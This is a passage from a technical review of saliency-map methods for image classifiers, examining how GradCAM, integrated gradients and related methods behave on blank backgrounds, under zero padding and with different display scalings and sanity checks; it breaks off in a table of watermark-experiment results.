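HiResCAM has a different problem when there are several classes. The softmax depends only on differences between class scores, so adding the same amount to every score changes no probability. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) points out that HiResCAM maps can contain such shared amounts. If a white wall raises the scores for "dog", "cat" and every other class by 2, it will appear in the HiResCAM map for "dog" without making that label any more probable. The paper proposes ContrastiveCAMs,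 which combine the HiResCAM maps of all the classes into a map specific to one class. This would remove the wall, since its contribution to "dog" minus its contribution to "cat" is zero.

### Guided GradCAM and Expected Grad-CAM

GradCAM's grid is too coarse to show fine detail, so Selvaraju and colleagues also proposed Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the stretched grid, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map. The product is zero wherever either map is zero, so it leaves out anything that either map misses. Where both are nonzero, GradCAM's errors rescale the guided backpropagation values.

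In the masked VGG16, Guided GradCAM would highlight nothing in the unseen zone. The zero weights stop guided backpropagation's signal before it reaches those pixels, so the product of the two maps is zero there whatever the GradCAM values are. This requires weights of exactly zero. If the network uses a region even slightly, guided backpropagation can leave a faint pattern there, and GradCAM can amplify it when the region has large activations. Neither method multiplies by pixel values, so brightness can affect the product only through the activations and through which units are on or off.

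Guided backpropagation also adds convincing detail that may have little to do with the prediction. Draelos and Carin cite earlier work showing that it partly reconstructs the input image, and that Guided GradCAM maps still look convincing after the network's weights are randomised. *Signal or noise?*, a 2026 study of electrocardiogram classifiers, compared maps from networks trained on the same data with different random starting weights. The average correlation between two such maps was 0.29 for Guided GradCAM, the lowest of the methods tested, and 0.82 for SmoothGrad, the highest. Some of this disagreement may reflect real differences between the networks, which can rely on different features.

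Another group of variants changes how GradCAM calculates its weights. Integrated Grad-CAM deals with saturation by averaging along a path from a baseline image. According to *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), this makes the map less dependent on the gradient at a single input. But with a fixed baseline, the method has the same blind spot as integrated gradients. In *Expected Grad-CAM*, Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues (2024) replace the fixed baseline with samples from a reference data set, as expected gradients does, and smooth the result with random noise.

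In Expected Grad-CAM, the sampled baselines affect only the weights. The method still multiplies each activation map by a single weight and adds up the results, so a different baseline rescales a filter's whole map and can't dim one part relative to another. It could therefore still highlight the unseen zone in the masked VGG16, like the other methods that use a single weight per map.

Buono and colleagues report that Expected Grad-CAM did well on many metrics, including infidelity, which measures how well a map predicts the change in output when someone perturbs the image (lower is better). On ImageNet with VGG16, Expected Grad-CAM scored 4.99, HiResCAM 5.73 and GradCAM 8.12. HiResCAM's maps appeared much less stable under small changes to the image, with a maximum sensitivity of 1.00 compared with 0.27 for GradCAM. This would be a drawback of dropping the average. However, the stability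 figures need checking, because the rows for Integrated Grad-CAM and AblationCAM in the same table are identical in seven of eight columns, which suggests a mistake in the table or the software.

### Tests with changed brightness

Recent studies have come close to testing how brightness affects GradCAM in trained networks, but none of the following isolates it.

Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI*, raised the brightness of skin photographs by 15% and also applied five other changes. They measured how stable GradCAM++ and integrated gradients were on 16 images from each of three sources. The average stability scores were 0.751, 0.744 and 0.708. Each score combines all six changes and both methods, so we can't tell from them whether brightness had a large effect on GradCAM++ or none.

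*AgroXAI*, a 2026 study of plant-disease classifiers, tests four mild changes, including a brightness shift of 0.03, and checks whether the predicted class stays the same. This check is important because a map should change if the network's reasoning does. But a shift of about 3% of the brightness range is far smaller than the difference between a white background and a dark object.

In *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), saliency maps of mammograms changed noticeably at a lower radiation dose, while the classifier's accuracy remained stable. The maps came from EigenCAM and AblationCAM, not GradCAM. A lower dose also makes an X-ray image noisier, so brightness may not have caused the change. Stable accuracy also doesn't prove that the network kept using the same parts of the image.

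*One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) says that GradCAM's averaging makes it miss small or low-contrast features. That fits the 2 × 2 example, in which the dim half was the relevant one, but the claim comes from the paper's review of earlier methods, not from an experiment on contrast.

Some misplaced highlights have causes other than GradCAM's gradient averaging. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), GradCAM maps from DenseNet121 mostly showed a blob in the lower left or lower right that did not follow the shape of the defects and barely depended on the image. A standard DenseNet averages its activation maps before the linear layer, so HiResCAM would have produced the same blobs at the last convolutional layer.

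The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) sets an exercise that comes closer to the right test. Its classifier has learned to rely on a small white marker in the corner of the image. Students reduce the marker's brightness from 1.0 to 0.6, then check whether the classifier still relies on it and whether GradCAM still highlights it. Comparing accuracy with and without the marker measures reliance without a saliency map. The book doesn't give the answer, but if reliance stayed the same while the highlight faded, GradCAM would probably be the cause.

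An even cleaner test would be to fill the bottom 54 rows of the masked VGG16's input with uniform grey and vary its brightness. The class score and the weights that GradCAM gives the activation maps would stay the same, because both depend only on cells that those rows can't affect. Any change in the highlight there would come from the activations alone.

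## What networks do with a blank background

We can work out by hand how a single convolutional layer responds to a uniform region, such as a grey fill or a blank background.

### One filter on a uniform patch

If every pixel under a filter has the same value c, the weighted sum simplifies to

response = c · (sum of the weights) + b

so only the total of the weights matters, not their arrangement. The edge filter with weights of −1, 0 and 1 in each row, which Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023), in *Padding Aware Neurons*, call the Prewitt filter, has a total of zero and so returns only its bias. A filter that detects bright blobs has a positive total, and one that detects dark blobs has a negative total.

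The table gives the outputs of three such filters after the ReLU, with black encoded as 0 and white as 1. The biases are made up for illustration.

| Filter | Sum of weights | Bias | Black patch | White patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge (−1, 0, 1 in each row) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bright blob (nine weights of 0.1) | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Dark blob (nine weights of −0.1) | −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

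A blank black area can therefore activate a filter more strongly than a blank white one. Whether GradCAM highlights a white background depends on which filters the network has learned and how it weights them, not only on brightness.

### Why an all-zero region does not stay at zero

In a network without biases, a region of zeros produces zeros in every layer. Biases change this in the first layer. The edge filter above turns a black region into a uniform 0.2, and a second-layer filter with nine weights of 0.1 turns that into 0.18 plus its own bias. Each later layer turns the uniform region it receives into another uniform region, whose value depends on the weights and biases up to that point. Gradient × input gives these black pixels a score of zero, although every layer has computed something from them.

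The uniform part of a feature map shrinks with depth, because filters near its edge also cover what lies outside it. A cell's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect the cell's value. In VGG16, a cell in the last convolutional layer has a receptive field 196 pixels wide, and the whole image is 224 pixels wide. A cell over the blank background in a GradCAM map usually has the object in its receptive field too, so its activation isn't a response to the background alone.

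### The edge that padding adds

When black is encoded as 0, the usual zero padding creates an edge on all four sides of a white image but none around a black one. At the left border, the Prewitt filter's left column lies over the padding and its right column over the image, so the filter returns three times the image's pixel value before the bias is added. The table shows this response for different encodings.

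| Pixel encoding | Black image | Middle-grey image | White image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| −1 to 0 | −3 | −1.5 | 0 |

Mean-centring makes the frame roughly middle grey. Black and white images then both have edges, half as strong as before and with opposite signs. After the ReLU, this filter responds at the left border of the white image and the right border of the black one. The only colour without an edge is the one encoded as zero, which also receives zero attribution under gradient × input.

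Even that colour prevents an edge at the image border only in the first layer. Networks usually pad every layer with zeros, but the biases make the activations nonzero after the first layer, so the padding no longer matches them. In the black region above, the second-layer filter returns 0.18 in the interior, 0.12 along a border and 0.08 in a corner, before its bias is added.

### A traffic-light detector with a blank input

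Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) observed this in a trained traffic-light detector in *Mind the Pad*. The detector found a small light with a high score in one frame of a driving video and missed it completely in the next, although the scene had moved only slightly. To remove the effects of the scene, they fed the detector an image of zeros and averaged the activation maps in each layer.

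The first layer's average map was constant. The second was constant except for a border one pixel wide, which was lower on the left and higher on the other three sides. The border grew thicker and more varied with depth, and by the eighth layer lines had begun to spread inwards. The same lines appeared in the average maps for real road scenes.

They also affected the detector's output. In a band near the top of the image, the detector was biased towards predicting "background", and it gave a clearly visible traffic light there a score of only 7%. Moving the picture up or down made the light detectable again. When Alsallakh and colleagues replaced the zeros with a mirror image of the pixels at the border, the blind spot disappeared. With that padding, a constant image gives constant maps in every layer, because the padding no longer creates an edge at the border.

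The borders differed partly because of how the network shrinks its feature maps. When a filter moves two pixels at a time across a 224-pixel image, it can reach the padding at the top and left but not at the bottom and right. Images of 225 pixels avoid this, and retraining five ImageNet classifiers with them raised accuracy by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points.

Other networks behave like the detector. *Debugging the Internals of Convolutional Networks* describes the same zero-input test on DeepLab-V3, a network that labels every pixel. Most feature maps in the layer examined were constant, but several had lines that also appeared with natural images. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues looked for filters whose responses at the image border differ clearly from their responses elsewhere, including at ordinary edges. These filters made up 2.0% of the total in ResNet-50, 2.7% in MobileNetV3 and 1.7% in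 GoogLeNet. The example filters they examined stopped detecting the border when the padding used reflected pixels instead of zeros.

If GradCAM gives a large positive weight to a filter that responds to padding, the map will highlight the border of a blank background. In VGG16, only the four central cells of the 14 × 14 map have receptive fields that stay inside the image, so padding can influence nearly the whole map, though probably only weakly near the middle. Padding might also explain the blobs that appeared in the lower corners of DenseNet121's GradCAM maps almost regardless of the image. Switching to reflected padding would be a simple way to check, but it can also change the network's predictions.

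### Black and white canvases

Networks get position information from the image border, even when the image has no content. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Position, Padding and Predictions*, added a small module to VGG16 and ResNet-152 and kept the networks' trained weights fixed. They trained the module to draw a map of horizontal position, a smooth ramp from one side to the other, using only the network's internal features.

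On all-black and all-white images, the ramp produced from ResNet-152's features had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the correct one. For VGG16, the correlation was 0.75 on black and 0.87 on white. The module alone, working directly from the pixels, scored 0. We would expect VGG16 to do better on white if black was encoded as zero and only white had an edge in the first layer. But ResNet-152 shows no such difference, so this explanation is uncertain.

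Islam and colleagues also pasted CIFAR-10 pictures at random places on a black canvas of zeros or a white canvas of ones, and trained ResNet-18 to mark which pixels belonged to the picture. The network did better if it used zero padding or if the canvas was black. They conclude that the network can use position information from the borders. But the black canvas helped even without padding, perhaps for the simpler reason that zeros add nothing to a filter's weighted sum, whereas a white canvas changes the response of most filters that overlap it.

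The colour of a blank background can change how well a network works, so a difference between saliency maps on black and white canvases may come from the network instead of the saliency method. Researchers who test saliency maps by pasting objects onto a canvas usually treat the canvas colour as a minor detail.

### Why gradients are larger in the centre

Padding also affects the raw gradient by changing how many routes connect a pixel to the output. A simple example is a row of five pixels and a filter three pixels wide whose weights are all 1, with no ReLU. If the score is the sum of the final outputs, a pixel's gradient equals its number of routes.

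| Network | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, no padding | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Two layers, zero padding | 5 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Three layers, zero padding | 13 | 22 | 25 | 22 | 13 |
| Two layers, mirrored padding | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

This network treats all five pixels alike, yet with zero padding its raw gradient is nearly twice as large in the middle as at the ends. The pattern is the same for every image, including a blank one. In two dimensions the horizontal and vertical counts multiply, so after two zero-padded layers the centre of a 5 × 5 image has 81 routes and a corner has 25. In *Convolutional Networks are Inherently Foveated*, Alsallakh, Miglani and colleagues show that without padding the gap between centre and edge grows exponentially with the number of layers, and that zero padding greatly reduces the gap but doesn't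 remove it.

Random weights have mixed signs, so contributions to a pixel's gradient along different routes through the network partly cancel, but a pixel with more routes still tends to have a larger gradient. This fits the results of *When Random Saliency Looks Trained*, an ICML 2026 paper. It changes one design choice at a time and traces a centre bias in the saliency maps of convolutional networks to zero padding and the growth of receptive fields. The bias persists with random weights and with random inputs, so it doesn't depend on training or on what a photograph shows. That helps explain why the maps of random networks can resemble those of trained ones.

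The bias is largely absent in fully connected networks and vision transformers. A fully connected layer has a separate weight for every pixel, so a corner pixel has as many paths to the output as a central one. A vision transformer divides the image into square patches and passes information between every pair of them, so a patch at the edge is connected to as many others as a patch in the centre.

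The study also moved objects into the corners of images and used the Center-Shift Index to measure how far the saliency followed them. In trained networks some of the saliency moved towards the object, while in random networks the centre bias still dominated. Ordinary photographs would hide this difference, because the most commonly used datasets have too many objects near the centre (Szabó and Horváth, 2021, *Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets*). A map that favours the centre will therefore often cover the object and leave the background dark, whatever the network has learned, and it will score well against human outlines for the same reason.

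### Background patches in vision transformers

Vision transformers have a different problem with blank backgrounds. They represent each patch of the image as a list of numbers called a token, which every layer updates using information from the other tokens. An extra token, called CLS, summarizes the whole image. People often use the attention map, which shows how much weight the CLS token gives each patch, to explain the network's output.

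In many of these maps, a few isolated background patches stand out. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, traced them to tokens with unusually large norms. In the largest version of DINOv2, a network trained without labels, most tokens had norms below 100, but 2.37% had norms above 150. These outliers occurred in patches very similar to their neighbours, often in uniform background. They emerged around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of training.

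Darcet and colleagues then tested what the outlier tokens contain. A simple classifier predicted a patch's position from its token with 22.8% accuracy for outliers and 41.7% for normal tokens. But accuracy at naming the type of aircraft in the whole picture from a single token was 79.1% for outliers and 17.1% for normal tokens. They conclude that the network discards the local content of uninformative patches and uses their tokens to store information about the whole image.

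The remedy was to add a few extra tokens, called registers, which belong to no patch. Training with registers removed the outliers from the patches and made the attention maps smoother. On one standard collection of photographs, the share of objects that a simple algorithm could locate from DINOv2's features rose from 35.3% to 55.4%.

In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) confirmed that outliers in the largest DINOv2 are about 2.5 times as likely as normal patches to lie in areas with little information. They also found outliers in smaller networks, although Darcet and colleagues had mostly linked outliers to large ones. In a medium-sized DINOv2, some patches dominated the attention map without having a large norm, so a clean map of norms does not guarantee a clean attention map.

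Retraining may not be necessary either. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) identifies a small set of neurons that create the outliers and reduces the artefacts by editing those neurons' activations when the network runs. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) breaks the outlier and register tokens down into separate features to study what each kind encodes.

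These experiments all concern attention maps and the tokens themselves, so their results may not carry over to gradient-based maps. A method that multiplies activations by gradients may not highlight a token with ten times the usual norm, because transformers normalise each token before most processing steps, which removes differences in scale. When a token passes through this normalisation, making it ten times as large also makes its gradient a tenth as large, so the product stays the same. The raw gradient with respect to the pixels could even be small in that token's patch, because the token has kept little of the patch's own content. Comparing gradient-based maps from the same architecture with and without registers would help to show whether the results carry over.

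An attention highlight on a patch of empty sky may therefore correctly show where the network gets its information, even though that information is about the aircraft. The highlight does not mean that the sky itself is evidence for the label.

### When a highlight on a blank area is false

A highlight is false under any interpretation if the highlighted area cannot affect the output. GradCAM produces such highlights in the part of the image hidden from the masked VGG16. The raw gradient cannot produce them, because it is zero wherever changing a pixel has no effect. Even the centre bias is part of a correct derivative. A central pixel with more routes to the output has more influence on the score, but that influence may be unrelated to what the network has learned.

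Blank areas can also be real evidence for a class. In a handwritten 3, the gaps on the left distinguish it from an 8. A stroke across them should lower the score for "3", so the raw gradient is correct to highlight them. IG with a black baseline leaves the gaps dark, as does gradient × input when black is encoded as 0. Someone who judged the maps against the digit's outline would count the raw gradient's highlight as noise.

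Cohen and Gilmore (2026), in *ConwayNet*, measured this sensitivity without using gradients. They trained a small convolutional network without padding on MNIST and replaced some pixels of the test images with random noise. Accuracy fell to 74.4% when they replaced all of the digit's pixels and to 67.0% when they replaced the same number of background pixels. When they kept the noise at least three pixels away from the digit, accuracy was 86.2%. The background near the strokes therefore seems to matter more than the background further out, as we would expect if an extra mark can turn one digit into another.

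Part of the drop probably occurred because the network had trained only on clean digits, so the noise was unfamiliar. But the result still does not support treating every background highlight in such a network as an error. The raw gradient was about three times as large per pixel on the digit as off it, so it did not indicate that noise in the background would do more damage.

A map with a clean background can also be misleading. Cohen and Gilmore built other networks in which a fixed rule, modelled on Conway's Game of Life, adjusts each unit according to its neighbours' inputs. In a fully connected version, the raw gradient was concentrated on the digit, yet background noise reduced accuracy more than noise on the digit did (to 79.8%, compared with 85.3%). They attributed the map's clean background to the fixed rule, which the whole gradient passed through. In the convolutional version,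 the map also favoured the digit, and noise on the digit did reduce accuracy more (to 60.5%, compared with 96.3% for background noise).

The size of the change also matters, because the raw gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. Suppose the edge filter from the start of this section has a bias of −0.2 instead of 0.2. It then outputs 0 on a blank area, and no gradient passes through it. Yet adding a white line one pixel wide to a black area would raise the filter's output next to the line to 2.8.

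Repainting the area in another uniform colour would also miss this sensitivity. In the area's interior, the edge filter's output is the same on black as on white, so the class score might not change. Someone could then wrongly conclude that the score doesn't depend on the area, even though drawing a line there would change it.

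## How signs, clipping and rescaling change what a map shows

Whether a blank area looks highlighted also depends on what software does to the scores after the saliency method has computed them. This display scaling usually combines some of four steps:

- Taking absolute values turns a score of −0.81 into 0.81, so evidence against a class looks the same as evidence for it.
- Keeping only positive scores sets every negative score to zero.
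- Min-max scaling replaces each score v with (v − min)/(max − min), so the lowest score becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.
- Clipping at the 99th percentile lowers the top 1% of scores to the value that the other 99% do not exceed.

Researchers also apply such steps before they evaluate maps. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark that uses 1,000 images, took absolute values of every map, then applied min-max scaling, because some of its methods give signed scores and others give only positive ones. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) took absolute values, smoothed the maps and scaled each one to its 99th percentile.

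### One map, three pictures

The four-pixel model's IG map from a white baseline gives different pictures depending on the processing.

| Processing | Each background pixel | Object pixel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.81 |
| Min-max scaling | 1 | 0 |
| Absolute values, then min-max scaling | 0 | 1 |
| Positive scores only | 0 | 0 |

When integrated gradients (IG) assigns negative scores to the object and zero to the blank background, min-max scaling makes the background bright. Taking absolute values before scaling makes the object bright instead, and keeping only positive scores leaves the map empty.

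In *GradCam*, a thread on the PyTorch forum, a user describes an MNIST network that recognised a handwritten 4 with a probability of 0.999 but produced a blank GradCAM map for "4". When the user removed GradCAM's final ReLU, scores as low as −50 appeared. A reply suggested saturation as a possible cause. The user proposed replacing the ReLU with absolute values, but that would have shown the −50 as the strongest highlight without explaining why it was negative.

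Dropping negative scores can also improve a map's measured quality. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) tested this on VGG16 and ResNet50, after subtracting each score's average over all classes. In a picture of a cat and a dog, the signed map for one animal could show the other as counter-evidence. Keeping only the positive scores removed this counter-evidence and substantially improved the localisation results. Like other comparisons with human annotations, localisation metrics penalise counter-evidence outside the annotated region even if the network uses it.

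No single choice works best everywhere. *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* (2026) explained classifiers of heart recordings. Absolute values worked best for maps of the standard 12-lead recordings. But when the researchers transferred those maps to a three-dimensional reconstruction of the heart's activity, taking absolute values lowered a rank correlation used to judge them to −0.07.

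### Faint differences and single outliers

Suppose a 4 × 4 saliency map of a nearly blank image has fifteen cells at 0.010 and one at 0.008. Min-max scaling displays the fifteen cells at full brightness and the other one as black, so scores that differ by only a fifth appear with the greatest contrast a screen can show.

Dividing by the largest absolute value instead gives 1 and 0.8, which preserves the ratio and keeps zero at zero. *Playing the network backward* (2026) uses this scaling for several of its metrics. The scaling still removes the overall size of the scores, so a map with fifteen cells at 10 and one at 8 would look identical.

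A single large score can hide the object in a map. If one pixel scores 100, the object's pixels score 1 and everything else scores 0, min-max scaling reduces the object's scores to 0.01, which is practically invisible. Clipping at the 99th percentile can fix this. In a map of 100 × 100 pixels with an object of 400 pixels, the 99th percentile is 1, so the outlier drops to 1 and the object appears at full brightness. But if the object covers only 50 pixels, the 99th percentile is 0 and clipping sets the whole map to 0.

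### Replacing the network's weights

If a saliency map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when the trained weights are replaced with random numbers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. For Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, they randomized the weights in 17 stages, from the output down, until the whole network was random. At each stage they compared the new map with the original.

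The raw gradient and GradCAM maps changed when the network's layers were randomized, but the guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM maps barely did, however much of the network was random. For gradient × input and IG, the measured similarity between the original and new maps depended on whether the signs were kept. The outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomization, and the rank correlation between the maps' absolute values stayed high. With the signs kept, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

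The signed comparison matters because of an earlier dispute. The same group had reported in a 2018 workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, that random and trained networks produce similar maps. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in *A Note about* that, for IG, the similarity arose because the analysis dropped the signs and counted blank pixels, whose attributions the baseline forces to zero. They examined only IG on MNIST and stated that they were not showing IG to be trustworthy.

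### How shared zeros create a correlation

Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, and IG with a black baseline gives black pixels a score of zero in any network, trained or random.

To see how much this matters, take two unrelated maps in which the same 80% of pixels are zero and the rest are independent normal values with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The absolute value of such a number averages √(2/π), or about 0.798. For the absolute maps this gives

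mean = 0.2 · 0.798 = 0.160

covariance = 0.2 · 0.798² − 0.160² = 0.102

variance = 0.2 · 1 − 0.160² = 0.175

correlation = 0.102 / 0.175 = 0.58

This is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which uses the size of the scores. Rank correlation, which both sides of the dispute used, uses only their order and is even more affected.

| Two unrelated maps | Signs kept | Absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| No shared zeros | 0 | 0 |
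| 80% shared zeros, Pearson correlation | 0 | 0.58 |
| 80% shared zeros, rank correlation | 0 | 0.98 |

Taking absolute values makes every stroke pixel score higher than every blank pixel in both maps, so the maps agree on which pixels score high. If the signs are kept, about half of the stroke pixels have negative scores, and this agreement cancels out.

Sundararajan and Taly's measurements on 50 MNIST images match this closely. After randomisation, the rank correlation was nearly 1 for absolute values over all pixels, about 0.4 for absolute values over the non-black pixels, and 0 with the signs kept.

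The remaining 0.4 comes from brightness. IG's multiplier is the same for both networks, so bright pixels tend to have large scores in both maps. When Sundararajan and Taly multiplied digits by random numbers instead of gradients, the average correlation was 0.424. In a similar experiment with ImageNet photographs, Adebayo and colleagues multiplied the same photograph by two unrelated sets of random numbers and found that it dominated both products. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) removed the multiplier from IG and several related methods, and their maps then changed when the weights were randomised.

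The reply therefore explains the MNIST correlations well, but the pictures are still misleading. On ImageNet, two measures of visual similarity also stayed high for gradient × input and IG, even though Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs when computing them. Rescaling hides another difference. As Sundararajan and Taly randomised the network, the sum of the IG scores approached zero because the network no longer favoured the original label. Their pictures did not show this because the two researchers had stretched every map to the full range from 0 to 255.

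### What the weight test can and cannot detect

A map can pass the test by being noisy. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved that unrelated random noise gets close to the best possible score on one of the similarity measures, where lower is better, because the score falls as the covariance between the two maps falls towards zero. Raw gradients look noisy, so part of their success may be unrelated to what the network learned. In a separate test that covered parts of the image with a blurred copy, guided backpropagation predicted the effect on the output better than the raw gradient, gradient × input or IG.

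Binder and colleagues also argue that a correct map should stay partly the same when the upper layers are randomised. They kept the lower layers of a trained VGG-16, randomised the rest, and computed LRP maps. A lake surface and an area of grass had low scores before and after randomisation. If the lower layers hardly respond to changes in a uniform surface, the upper layers can't use those changes, whether their weights are trained or random. Some similarity can also come from the centre bias that zero padding creates even in random networks.

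The outcome also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) combined several objects in one image and trained networks to label different ones. To pass this version, the maps had to follow the object that determined the label, and both the raw gradient and guided backpropagation did. Researchers still use the original version. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reported absolute rank and Pearson correlations, and found more similarity with the Pearson measure.

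### Methods that discard negative signals inside the network

Anyone who has saved the signed scores can undo a display step, but guided backpropagation discards negative signals at every ReLU, before the scores are computed. *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab, 2020) measured the effect in VGG-16 by comparing, for each photograph, the map for the highest-scoring class with the map for the lowest-scoring one. A similarity of 1 means that the map does not depend on the class it is supposed to explain.

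| Method | Positive signals only | Negative signals restored |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.99 | 0.44 (the raw gradient) |
| Rectified Gradients | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| LRP | 0.99 | 0.59 |

The positive-only versions also barely changed when the weights were randomised, while the versions with negative signals restored did change. Restoring those signals doesn't fully solve the problem, because even the raw gradient gave similar-looking maps for different classes in many photographs.

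A small calculation suggests why this happens. Suppose a signal travels back through three layers of two units, and each unit receives twice its own signal plus its neighbour's. A class that starts with (1, 0) ends with (14, 13), and one that starts with (0, 1) ends with (13, 14), so the two maps are almost the same. If each unit instead subtracts its neighbour's signal, the results are (14, −13) and (−13, 14), which are nearly opposite. Taking absolute values for display would make these two maps look alike as well.

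GradCAM is vulnerable to the same change. The similarity between its maps for different classes rose from 0.03 to 0.69 when Khakzar and colleagues made every term positive before adding up the activation maps.

### Comparing CLIP's scores with human gaze

Two 2026 studies showed how much the processing can affect a conclusion about a model. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) tested whether attributions from CLIP, a type of network that scores how well a picture matches a caption, follow a pattern in human gaze. A 1999 experiment had found that people who hear "the boy will eat" look at a cake before anyone mentions it, whereas "the boy will move" has no such effect. The 2026 study used the experiment's original 18 pictures and computed the attributions with an extension of IG. It did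 not compare them with recordings of individual eye movements.

They measured the target object's score minus the average score of the other objects. Without normalisation, none of the four CLIP models showed a statistically significant effect. The effect was significant in all four when they kept only positive scores and rescaled them to sum to 1, in three when they shifted the scores so that the lowest became zero, and in two when they applied a softmax. In one model, the estimated effect was −4.42 and far from significant without normalisation, but 0.318 and clearly significant when they kept and rescaled only the positive scores.

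Shankar and colleagues conclude that negative scores are unreliable, or at least uninformative, for this task, but the result for shifted scores suggests another cause. Adding the same number to every object's score cannot change the difference between the target and the average of the others, so the shift alone cannot have created the effect. Rescaling each picture's scores to a common total probably did, by stopping a few pictures with very large scores from dominating the result. The researchers also based their choice of normalisation on the same 18 pictures as the main result, and they excluded a fifth model because it gave the target object negative scores.

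### Thresholds for chest X-rays

In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked models whether an X-ray showed a particular finding. They kept only the 1,880 cases in which editing the finding out of the marked region changed the answer but editing the rest of the image did not.

To compare a saliency map with the marked region, they applied min-max scaling, kept the pixels above the 90th percentile of the nonzero values, and drew boxes around the larger clusters. They repeated the comparison with a threshold tuned on 144 other questions for each method and model. Overlap is the area shared by the boxes and the marked region, divided by the area that either covers. Recall is the share of the marked region inside the boxes, and precision is the share of the boxes inside the marked region.

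| Method | Threshold | Overlap | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | fixed | 13.2% | 21.6% | 37.1% |
| IG | tuned | 26.4% | 75.5% | 34.5% |
| Covering patches (occlusion) | fixed | 20.4% | 41.4% | 44.9% |
| Covering patches (occlusion) | tuned | 25.8% | 67.1% | 37.6% |
| Attention head | fixed | 14.0% | 22.6% | 35.3% |
| Attention head | tuned | 25.3% | 70.2% | 30.8% |

Tuning doubled IG's overlap and moved it from last to first among these three methods, although IG itself did not change. All three stayed well below the 37.9% achieved by Xiong and colleagues' method, which covers whole anatomical regions and measures the effect on the answer.

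The gain came mostly from larger boxes. Another method in the study, gradient-weighted attention, highlighted nearly the whole image, with a recall of at least 99.9% on every data set. Its overlap averaged about 26.3% over the 1,880 cases, almost the same as tuned IG's. Its average precision was also about 26.3%, compared with 34.5% for tuned IG, so the IG maps contained some information about where the finding was.

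## Does the map follow the image or what the network learned?

A saliency map may highlight a printed tag on an X-ray because the network relies on the tag, or because the tag is bright and has sharp edges. To separate these explanations, Clark and colleagues trained networks on data in which the same mark was informative, uninformative or absent, then compared the networks' maps of the same images.

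### A watermark on cats and dogs

They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, each 128 × 128 pixels, with black encoded as 0 and white as 1. The mark was a translucent watermark, a pale logo with lettering that covered 1,983 pixels, or 12% of the image. It changed a pixel of value x to

1 − w(1 − x)

with w between 0.2 and 0.4. At w = 0.2, black becomes 0.8, middle grey becomes 0.9 and white stays white.

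In one training set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, so it was a useful clue. In another, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, and in the last, none did. Clark and colleagues trained 25 small convolutional networks on each kind of data. The table shows their AUC for telling dogs from cats, multiplied by 100 (50 is chance).

| Watermark in training | Tested with informative watermark | Tested with uninformative watermark | Tested without watermark |
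|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Uninformative | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| Absent | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The networks trained with an informative watermark did rely on it, because their AUC fell by 13 points once it no longer indicated the class. They also used the animals, since a classifier that used only the watermark would score 80 on the informative data, well below their 92.3.

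For the maps, Clark and colleagues made two versions of every test photograph, one with the watermark and one without. They took the absolute value of each score, averaged the three colour channels, and computed the relative importance of the watermarked area (RIW):

RIW = (average score of the watermark's pixels) / (average score of all pixels)

An RIW of 1 means the watermark's pixels score no higher than average. The maximum is about 8.3, when every other pixel scores zero. At an RIW of 2, the watermark receives about a quarter of the map's total score.

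They tested integrated gradients (IG), two versions of LRP, Gradient SHAP and deconvolution. Gradient SHAP averages gradients at random points between baselines and the input, then multiplies by the difference from the baseline. Deconvolution sends a signal backwards like a gradient, but at each ReLU it discards negative signals, whether or not the unit was on. For comparison, they also computed RIW for two "maps" that involve no network: the photograph itself and the output of a Laplace filter, an edge detector that adds up a pixel's four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel. The table gives the average RIW for cat photographs with and without the watermark.

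| Method | Informative in training | Uninformative in training | Absent in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 / 1.06 | 1.36 / 1.08 | 1.82 / 1.24 |
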